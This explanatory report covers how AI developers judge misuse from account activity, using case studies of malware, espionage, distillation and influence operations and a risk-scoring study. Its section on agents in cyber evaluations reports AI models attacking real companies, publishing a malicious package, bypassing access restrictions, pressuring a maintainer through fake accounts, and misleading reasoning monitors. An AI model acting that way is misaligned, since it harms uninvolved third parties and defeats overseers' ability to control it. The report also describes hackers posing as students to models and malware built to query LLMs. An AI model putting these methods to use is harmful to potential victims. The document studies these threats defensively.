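# Inferring intent and capability from AI account activity

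## What a developer sees and what it has to infer

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their AI models online through user accounts, and they can record much of what passes through each account. Some people use the models for fraud, computer intrusion, propaganda, weapons work or planning violence. To stop them, a company has to judge from an account's activity what the user is trying to do, how far they have got, and how much damage they could cause. It can then keep watching, restrict the account, ban it, or make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police or another authority without being asked.

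The evidence concerns an account and the judgement concerns a person. Much of what would settle the matter happens where the company cannot look.

### What account activity contains

Account activity, or telemetry, is whatever a developer can record about an account. Most of it is content, meaning the prompts a user writes and the outputs the model returns. Many people now use models as agents that run commands, open files and browse websites for them, and the record includes these tool calls too. The developer can also record sign-up and payment details, the timing of requests, network addresses, and any flags from automated safety systems.

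How long the record lasts depends on the product. When customers connect their own software to OpenAI's models through an API, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is necessary to protect others. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are models that scan traffic for particular kinds of violation. OpenAI classes billing information, usage statistics and user profiles separately as "system data", which contains no customer content.

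Account data can be revealing even without the content of conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a researcher who was planning experiments on avian influenza. This person connected through rented servers in the United States from a region Anthropic does not serve, and used a privacy-focused email provider with an auto-generated username. These details are good evidence of concealment but much weaker evidence of a harmful purpose, since anyone in an unsupported region has to hide their location to use Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

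### What it leaves out

The largest gap in what a developer can see is the user's work elsewhere. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a case from autumn 2025 in which the company banned accounts that were developing malware. Its models had not run any of the tools, and it could not verify what the users did with them. There is a similar gap with influence operations. Anthropic often sees one while its organisers are still choosing targets and drafting posts, earlier than a social network would. Once the operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and depends on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies.

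A developer sees more and has to infer less when the model does the work itself. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had Claude run commands against victims' systems and harvest their credentials, so part of the intrusion was visible in the account's activity. Users can also reveal outcomes in later requests. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask what had gone wrong, so Anthropic concluded that the test had apparently failed.

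A developer also can't see what its users do with other companies' models. Threat activity seldom stays on one platform, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that it does not always stay on one AI model. The autumn 2025 edition describes a likely Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. So when an account goes quiet after a refusal, the user may have given up or taken the request to a competitor.

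An account does not necessarily correspond to one person. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Some accounts are reseller relays, which pass on the requests of many customers. One person may also use many accounts. The malware developer in OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for one conversation about one small improvement to the code before abandoning it and opening another, so no single account showed the whole project. OpenAI's automated detection still found the activity, and a public code repository that offered the malware as a gaming tool showed that the developer was distributing it.

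Some customers also have a zero data retention agreement. Under OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep prompts or responses once it has processed a request, and its staff cannot review them. Automated checks still run, but the existing ones judge each interaction alone. They can miss a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one, an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic keeps its classifier results even under zero retention, so it may know that an account has tripped a classifier several times without having the text that would explain why.

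The two companies responded differently at first. From June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that espionage and extortion campaigns only become visible across many requests. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare related interactions while the content stays either in the customer's storage or in OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar approach, in which the data stays in the customer's cloud and flags go to the customer's own staff. Both designs make it possible to detect patterns over time, but the developer's staff no longer read the conversations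 unless the customer chooses to share them.

### Intent, capability and uplift

Intent is what the user is trying to achieve. Capability is what the user could achieve with the skills, resources and tools available, including the model. The two vary independently. A professional security tester may have the skills to rob a bank's customers but no wish to do so, while an angry novice may want to rob them but lack the skills.

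Uplift is how much more a user can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic assesses it in terms of speed, scale and depth, and a reassuring finding about one may not apply to the others. For example, OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the malware developers of 2025 novel capabilities that they could not have got from public resources. That finding is about depth and doesn't establish how much time the models saved them.

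A user's progress towards harm has three steps. Experimentation means trying out what a model can do, with no harmful act under way or in preparation. Preparation means building tools, plans or material for a later harmful act. Operational misuse means using the model as part of a harmful act already under way against real people or systems.

These steps describe what the user is doing, and a request alone seldom shows which one applies. The clearest example is HONESTCUE, malware described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the February edition of a series by Google's team for tracking hostile actors. HONESTCUE sends a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model and runs the code it receives. Google's analysts judged that someone who didn't know about the malware would be unlikely to call the prompt malicious. The same prompt could come from a curious programmer,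 the malware's author running a test, or a victim's infected computer.

The same problem arises outside code. Much of biology is dual use, meaning that it can serve both harmful and legitimate ends, because the same findings can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic also describes a Russian procurement manager whose requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches each looked mundane. Another document in the same account revealed their purpose. It was a briefing to the manager's director on how to get round European trade controls.

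OpenAI noticed that the 2025 malware developer kept returning to the same code across conversations, and took this as a sign of ongoing development rather than occasional testing. Such repetition is a reasonable way to tell experimentation from something more serious, but it is less useful for telling a criminal from a security firm, which also works on the same code for weeks.

The accounts with the plainest evidence of intent may belong to the less capable users. Anthropic points out in its discussion of biology that a user who announces a harmful aim is often not very sophisticated, because sophisticated actors know that developers are watching. A user's intent may also differ from the purpose of the programme the user works for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

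### From flag to ban

Most cases begin with an automated flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes the company's process. OpenAI scans its service with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that match files against known material. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, since an automated system may detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. They can dismiss the case, find a violation, or escalate it.

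OpenAI disables an account for a bannable offence, and it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a limited subset of cases more deeply, those with indicators of serious real-world harm, and assess the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. It applies its referral criteria flexibly, because a user may never mention a target, a means or a date. OpenAI does not disclose most bans, including those for violence, to anyone but the user.

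*Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) also describes measures short of a ban, including warnings and extra instructions that Anthropic can give the model mid-conversation when a classifier flags possible spam or malware. To find signs of account-level misuse that single exchanges do not show, Anthropic summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six stages for handling organised misuse: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Detection can start outside the company. For example, the investigation of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic began with a tip from outside researchers, who also independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

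Developers work out who is behind the activity "where the evidence allows", but they can ban an account without knowing. Anthropic banned an account that was drafting specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it could not attribute the work to any specific entity. It also banned two accounts doing toxin research because they used Claude from unsupported regions, which it could establish without judging what the researchers wanted. A ban can therefore rest on a broken rule without a judgment about intent, but that judgment is harder to avoid when referring someone for a threat of violence.

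### The password stealer

Suppose that over three weeks one account is used to build a program that collects saved passwords from a computer, to check whether security products detect the program, and then to ask the model for help sorting a file of credentials.

The user may be a student. Computer security courses teach how such programs work, the detection checks may run on the student's own machine, and the file may be practice data from an instructor. The user saying so does little to confirm it, because hackers have made similar claims. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes state-backed hackers who posed to Gemini as students in capture-the-flag competitions, where players break into systems set up for the purpose.

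The user may instead be an authorised tester, hired by a company to attack its own network. In that case the credentials are real and belong to the client's employees, and the work is lawful because of a contract the developer has never seen. Attackers have used this cover story too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT31, a hacking group based in China, had told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a tool.

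The user may also be a criminal who is still preparing. In that case, the program works but isn't on anyone else's computer yet, and the file is an old leak the user bought or downloaded to practice sorting. The last possibility is that the program is already on victims' computers and the file is the data it has sent back.

A closer look at the file would help somewhat. A few dozen invented names would suggest a student, while thousands of entries from real organisations would make that less likely. But a tester, a criminal who bought a leak and an operator could all have a file of real entries. The tester's contract, the sale of the leak and the victims' own records would help tell them apart, but the developer can't see these from the account.

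The malware developers whom OpenAI banned in 2025 closely resemble this example. They asked for components of credential theft and ways to avoid detection, and OpenAI described some of the resulting code as not inherently malicious. A Telegram channel where they had posted evidence of their activities tied them to criminal groups. Their skill was also hard to judge, since some prompts required deep knowledge of Windows and others automated routine chores.

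### Where the views part

One view is that conduct on the platform shows risk well enough to act on. Anthropic took this approach when it summarised the activity of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100. Another view is that a developer should not call activity an operation until evidence from outside the account confirms it. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on such evidence, combining investigations of real break-ins with Gemini activity. A third approach bases access on who the user is and reserves the riskiest capabilities for people the developer has verified. Anthropic came to favour this for advanced biology. Some people also want developers to warn the police early, on signs that fall short of a definite plan, while others want them to wait for a credible and imminent threat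 to avoid exposing people who were only talking.

The disagreement is partly about base rates, meaning how common real misuse is across all accounts, and whether a developer can distinguish misuse from ordinary use that looks similar. It is also about whether activity shows what a user can do or mostly what the model can do, whether the standards of intelligence analysis would improve the judgement, what can be learned from signals that were misread in the past, and how much evidence a developer needs for each response.

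## The view that conduct on the platform shows the risk

The best reason to think that a developer can judge risk from conduct on its own service is that some requests only make sense late in an attack. Someone who asks a model to write malware may be a student, but someone who asks for help moving from one hacked machine to the next inside a company's network has probably already hacked the first one, though the company may have hired them to do it. If this is right, a developer can find the serious actors by sorting accounts by the help they ask for, without knowing who the users are or what happened to their targets.

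*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied this approach to the 832 accounts mentioned earlier, which Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

### Sorting requests by technique

They sorted the activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do. Security teams use it to describe break-ins in the same terms. In the catalogue, a tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or taking data out. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and each technique has an ID number. For example, T1021 covers logging in to other machines through remote services. Its sub-technique T1021.004 covers doing so with SSH, a standard tool that administrators also use every day.

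Anthropic picked out the techniques in its summary of each account and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Most users wanted help with the early part of an attack. Of the 832 accounts, 574 used Claude to develop capabilities, and 560 used it to write malware. Almost two thirds used it to disguise code or files, and more than half used it to bypass or disable security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

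The catalogue therefore gives a developer a rough way to tell preparation from operational misuse. In the earlier example of the account building a password stealer, writing the program and checking it against security products would put the account with the majority, while using Claude to pull passwords off machines across somebody's network would put it in a much smaller group.

### Adding where ordinary formulas multiply

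Guru and colleagues call their 0-to-100 risk score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three components:

- **Threat (0 to 35 points)** covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence points to them and what they do to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the user's prompts and tool use.
- **Vulnerability (0 to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm the user asked for. It also depends on the interface, with the API and coding agents earning the most points because they can automate actions.
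- **Impact (0 to 30 points)** covers actual or potential consequences, using scores from safety classifiers and investigators' assessments.

The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

The names come from an ordinary risk formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times impact. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks a necessary ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve defenders' attention, and for that purpose a zero for any factor is a problem because it may only mean that the developer can't see something.

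They give two scenarios. In the first, an inexperienced user playing with a coding agent accidentally creates a working exploit that can spread between machines. The user has no harmful intent, so the multiplied score is zero, but the dangerous code exists, and the developer would want to know about it and add safeguards. In the second, an openly malicious user gets Claude to write working malware, with no sign yet that they have used it on anyone. Without a victim the impact is zero, so the product is also zero while the developer could still step in early.

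The table below uses invented points to compare these accounts with one that shows modest signs of every component. The multiplied score is the product of the components, each expressed as a fraction of its maximum, so the last row is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 14 out of 100.

| Account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exploit, no harmful intent | 0 | 28 | 24 | 52 | 0 |
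| Malicious malware author, no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Modest signs of everything | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 14 |

Adding the component scores ensures that both the accidental exploit and the malware author get noticed. But it also gives three very different accounts almost the same score, so telling an accident from a criminal project requires checking the components. An account with no Threat points can score 65, above the 46.8 average for banned accounts. Skill also earns Threat points, so an honest security tester gets some too.

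The accidental exploit is a better argument than the malware scenario for adding the scores instead of multiplying them. That user had no intent for further evidence to reveal, so the product would stay at zero. ARiES counts potential consequences under Impact, so working malware would presumably earn some points there even without a victim, and the product would not be zero.

Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is therefore reasonable to use the score to decide which accounts to investigate first. It is a poor basis for automatic bans, because a developer who banned everyone scoring above 50 would ban the person with the accidental exploit.

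### What the high scorers had in common

Lateral movement was by far the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, nearly ten points above the overall mean. Other work from inside a compromised network was three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. This included extracting stored credentials, logging in to remote machines and planting web shells (small programs that let an attacker run commands on a web server). Targeted phishing and evasion were about as common among the lowest scorers as among the highest.

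The factors that threat investigators usually look at were much worse predictors of the risk score. A user's apparent skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of their score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each factor accounts for only 7% or 8% of the variation. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. GTG-1002, a suspected state espionage campaign that scored the maximum of 100, used 30. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number.

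Guru and colleagues also checked whether Claude's grading of skill was driving the results. When they took skill out of the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 barely changed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, observations of account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system or network) rose by 8.9%, and those of automated exfiltration (automatically copying data out of a network) rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that users, including those with little skill of their own, are moving from building tools to running live operations. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the techniques associated with high scores.

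### Covert distillation

Intrusion is a difficult case for this view because the victims' computers are outside the platform. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a much easier case. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic objects to covert, large-scale campaigns in which a competitor distills Claude without permission, usually through fake accounts. The competitor wants the outputs themselves, so the developer can see them being taken in real time.

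One such campaign was both tested and carried out on the platform. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent over twelve thousand requests, each using a different technique to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, which is valuable as training data. The vast majority failed. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

The trial alone might have been innocent, since an academic studying how models leak their reasoning could also try thousands of variations. The scaling up is much harder to explain as innocent. For comparison, Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. No plausible research project or ordinary business would use thousands of false identities to collect a model's reasoning on that scale.

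Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) covers earlier campaigns by three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together produced over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. As in the ScopeCreep case, a single request revealed very little, and the telling pattern ran across many accounts. A request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but it looks suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

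Fraud can look equally ordinary in a single exchange. In April 2026, Anthropic found a China-based studio using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that advertised their service as fully human. Over two weeks, these characters talked to at least 25,000 real users. In any one exchange, the instructions read like those of a normal role-play or companion product, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic found developer documentation for a feature that switched on only while an app store was reviewing the app. The case supports judging risk from conduct, provided the developer looks at everything the customer does.

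Even with distillation, some of the evidence came from outside the platform. To identify the labs, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its public product plans, and in some cases drew on what other companies had seen. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that buys transcripts can get Claude's outputs without sending the requests itself.

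A reviewer can also attribute an account's content to the wrong person. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. A reviewer could easily have mistaken that customer's purpose for the account holder's.

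These are also Anthropic's accusations against its competitors. None of the three labs it accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

### No innocent accounts to compare

The biggest weakness of the 832-account study is that Anthropic had already banned every account in it. The results show which banned accounts scored higher than others, but not whether lateral movement separates a criminal from an authorised tester.

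To judge how strongly a request indicates misuse, a developer needs a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often malicious users make the request than legitimate users do. The study found that 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude for lateral movement, but it doesn't give the rate for legitimate accounts. If that rate were 0.1%, the ratio would be 65 and the request would be strong evidence of misuse. If it were also 6.5%, the ratio would be 1 and the request would be no evidence of misuse. Lateral movement is rare among ordinary programmers but part of the job for many security testers, so the ratio is probably high when malicious users are compared with ordinary programmers and much lower when they are compared with security testers. Even with a high ratio, most alarms can be false if misuse is rare enough.

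The choice of accounts may also affect the correlations. From the accounts Anthropic had caught, Guru and colleagues picked those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. If Anthropic tends to notice an account because the user is obviously skilled or the harm is obvious, unskilled users who do little harm drop out of the sample. Skill and harm then look less closely related in the sample than they are among malicious users in general. This may partly explain the low correlation with skill.

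The result for lateral movement is also somewhat circular. Guru and colleagues scored techniques as well as accounts, and they gave lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells some of the highest weights, so accounts that use these techniques will tend to get high scores. Removing skill from the score was a good check on one component, but removing the technique weights as well would show how much of the ten-point gap remains.

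Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Better models may also explain part of it, because the Vulnerability component depends on what the model can do, so scores can rise after a new release even if users keep asking for the same things. What users asked for changed fairly little. The median was 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. The study is decent evidence that some users moved into live operations, but weaker evidence that the share of dangerous users grew by two thirds.

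The technique labels also don't distinguish between what a piece of code would do and what someone has done. A user who asks for a program that automatically copies files out of a network may not have got into any network. Guru and colleagues infer from the increase in such techniques that the users already had access. That inference is safe when Claude itself ran the commands on a victim's machine, but much less safe when Claude only wrote the program.

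Guru and colleagues did not check the scores against outcomes. To do so, researchers could score accounts when Anthropic first flags them, including those of legitimate security testers, and then check which accounts turn up in later investigations of real break-ins. Until someone does this, a high score mostly shows that an account resembles what Anthropic's investigators already consider dangerous.

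### When the agent chose the act

Judging users by conduct also assumes that the user wanted what happened in the account. That was a fair assumption when models only answered questions, but it is less safe now that they act as agents. Anthropic found this in 2026, when its own models broke into real systems during tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is based on a review of 141,006 test runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

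In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real. Anthropic later found a fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that this model tried to abandon the task but could not because of a flaw in the test, and then gained administrator-level access to a third party's system.

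The people who started the runs in these cases only wanted to measure what the models could do, but an investigator who saw only the commands would have good reason to call the cases operational misuse. They involve real victims, stolen credentials and work inside other people's networks, and much of this is the same conduct that distinguishes the high scorers in the ARiES study.

In July, Anthropic thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. By September, it had decided that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Anthropic showed the outputs from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. When Anthropic edited the record to make the simulation story less plausible, the model still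 attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

This is a problem for anyone reviewing an account, because the agent's written reasoning may be the most detailed explanation in the record. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read such reasoning, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. They too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

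Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar experience in its own tests, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

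It is unclear how often this happens to customers. All these models had been told to attack something, and they ran without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's released models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The exception is security testing, where a customer has a legitimate reason to give an agent much the same instruction. So security testers, who already look most like attackers, are also the users most at risk of looking guilty because of their agents.

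Milder cases have occurred outside dedicated hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

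These incidents differ from what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. In the four break-ins, the models were pursuing the task they had been given, but by means nobody had chosen. The user's instructions are therefore better evidence of intent than the agent's commands. The prompts did not specify which systems were in scope. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

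A reviewer can check whether the user named the target, whether they set any limits, and what they did when the results came back. A user who sees records from a stranger's database and asks for more has endorsed what the agent did. In the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, people set the strategy and directed the final download of stolen data. But long agent runs may contain no human reaction for the reviewer to judge. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and in the transcripts it analysed in depth, no human stepped in between the model's actions.

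## The view that an operation must be confirmed from outside the account

Account activity shows what a user asked for, but often not what happened next. Some investigators therefore want corroborating evidence from outside the account, such as a victim's records or a published post, before they call the activity an operation.

Under this view, a developer needs outside confirmation before drawing conclusions about an operation, but not necessarily before acting against an account. Google and OpenAI both ban accounts whose effects they can't confirm.

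Google is unusually well placed to confirm an operation from outside the account. It runs Gemini and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the affected organisations, so Google's analysts can compare what hackers asked the model with what they did on victims' networks. OpenAI relies more on searching the public internet for text that its models produced.

### From email addresses to phishing

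Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 threat tracker describes an unattributed hacking group it calls UNC6418. The group used Gemini to look for email addresses and sensitive account credentials. The email searches prove little, since recruiters, journalists and sales staff routinely make them. The credential search is more suspicious, although security firms also look for their clients' leaked passwords.

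Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of the same accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. The group had moved from preparation to operational misuse, and most innocent explanations for the searches became implausible. Many people look up addresses in the defence industry, but few unconnected to the campaign would have looked up exactly the accounts it later targeted. Google doesn't say how many accounts there were, though, and the match would almost rule out coincidence only if it covered hundreds of obscure addresses rather than a handful of well-known ministry ones.

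Google found a looser link between AI use and an operation in the case of Temp.HEX, a China-based group that used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on particular people, including some in Pakistan. The group soon included similar targets in Pakistan in a campaign, but Google saw no direct targeting as a result of the research. The research may well have been preparation, but it may also have been ordinary intelligence work, since spies gather information on many people they never attack.

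### The hotel Wi-Fi campaign

Anthropic could learn a lot from the Claude activity of GTG-20006, the Russia-linked espionage group that had Claude run commands on victims' systems. The group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrote and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. More than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS records, which tell a device where to find a website, so that guests' traffic went to the group's servers.

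Microsoft (2026) had observed the same kind of attack from the victims' side. From early May, it saw hackers redirecting traffic on hotel networks and sending guests fake browser and system updates. The updates installed malware that could record keystrokes, steal passwords and switch on the microphone. Microsoft attributed the campaign, which it calls CaptiveCrunch, to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service.

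The technical details are also consistent. Both companies describe malware that stops a computer's security software from updating, and phishing that tricks people into approving the hackers' login on a genuine Microsoft page. Anthropic's list of the group's malware includes "CloudSyncSvc", and Microsoft found a program that installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service".

Microsoft added evidence of compromised networks in several countries and a history of the group, which Anthropic could not have got from Claude accounts. The account data also filled gaps in Microsoft's evidence. Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had got into the hotel networks, and suspected a shared service because the affected venues used similar equipment. Anthropic reported that they had used stolen administrator credentials at the Wi-Fi companies. Microsoft could say only that AI might have helped to write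 one password stealer, based on its neat comments, whereas Anthropic had seen the group use Claude to develop its tools.

Microsoft's findings are not fully independent of Anthropic's. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on its investigation, so some of the agreement may come from shared information. However, Anthropic could not have supplied Microsoft's observations of hotel traffic, and the security firm ReliaQuest had reported part of the campaign a week earlier. Microsoft's report covers only some of Anthropic's allegations. It leaves out the alleged theft of a drone vision system's software and of more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

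### The dating apps

In the dating-app network described earlier, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, a Chinese studio had Claude play thousands of invented people. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that the characters were automated, to deflect requests for video calls and to take each conversation through a fixed series of stages. The developer of an honest companion app might also tell a model to stay in character, so a single exchange was not enough to reveal the deception.

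Someone reading one exchange would not see the rest of the business either. The apps showed customers about one real person for every three AI characters. The real people were paid workers who handled what Claude could not, such as live video calls. Another company's model suggested their text messages. Customers had to buy coins to keep talking. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but Anthropic gives no figure for what customers lost.

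This case supports a weaker claim than UNC6418 does. Much of the missing context may have been elsewhere in the studio's own accounts, and anyone could check the apps' advertising. Anthropic needed other companies mainly to stop the rest of the operation, so it told the other AI developers about the part that involved them and gave Apple and Google the identities behind the store listings.

### Experimental and deployed malware

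Google applies the same standard to malware that uses AI. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five such malware families, marking two as "experimental" and three as "observed in operations".

One of the experimental families was PROMPTFLUX, a program that hides behind a fake installer and prompts Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. One version requested a complete rewrite every hour. Google's evidence that nobody had deployed it came from the samples, in which the developer had disabled some unfinished features, including the function that would have let the program update itself, and had limited how often it could call Gemini. In that state, the program showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. The file names looked like lures for a wide range of ordinary users, which suggests the developer wanted to make money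 from it eventually.

PROMPTSTEAL was much simpler, but Google had seen it in use. The malware is disguised as an image generator. While the victim types prompts for pictures, it queries a language model for one-line Windows commands that collect documents and system information, runs them, and sends the results to the hackers. Google identified the users as APT28, a Russian government-backed group, and the targets as Ukrainian. Ukraine's computer emergency team had also reported the malware, under the name LAMEHUG. It was the first case Google had observed of malware querying a language model in a live operation.

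Google could not have found PROMPTSTEAL by watching Gemini accounts, because the malware used Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting service Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens. Russian hackers were using it against Ukraine. Google could see the other program, which was more inventive but had no known victims, because it used Gemini. A developer who judged the threat only from its own accounts would have wrongly ranked the more inventive program as the greater threat.

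The "experimental" label is better supported when it is based on the code than when it only means that nobody has found a victim. PROMPTFLUX couldn't do its job yet, so its lack of victims is not surprising. For HONESTCUE, the malware with the innocent-looking prompt described earlier, Google relied on less direct evidence: one person had submitted many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against antivirus products. This looks like someone testing a prototype, but the same person could also have had a finished version they didn't upload. Either label can also become outdated as the developer keeps working on the malware.

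### Whether anyone saw the posts

For influence operations, the outside evidence is often public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how its investigators search for generated text on social media and news sites, check who runs the pages that posted it, and count views and followers. They then rate the operation on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the content has spread. Category 3 means the content has reached several communities on several platforms, and Category 4 means it has reached mainstream media.

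In an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. One tweet, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. No one could have predicted the difference from the ChatGPT record, because it came from who posted the tweets. OpenAI put the operation at the top of Category 3.

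A campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina, got a higher rating even though its audience appears to have been smaller. Its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites had published some of its articles, so OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category 4. The scale is better at showing which barriers the content has crossed than how many people saw it, and it doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

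Outside evidence can also correct a developer's view of its own safeguards. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI found on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes that its models did not appear to have made. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The part OpenAI could find had attracted almost no attention. The most-viewed Pixiv meme had 108 views, and none of one channel's YouTube videos had more than four.

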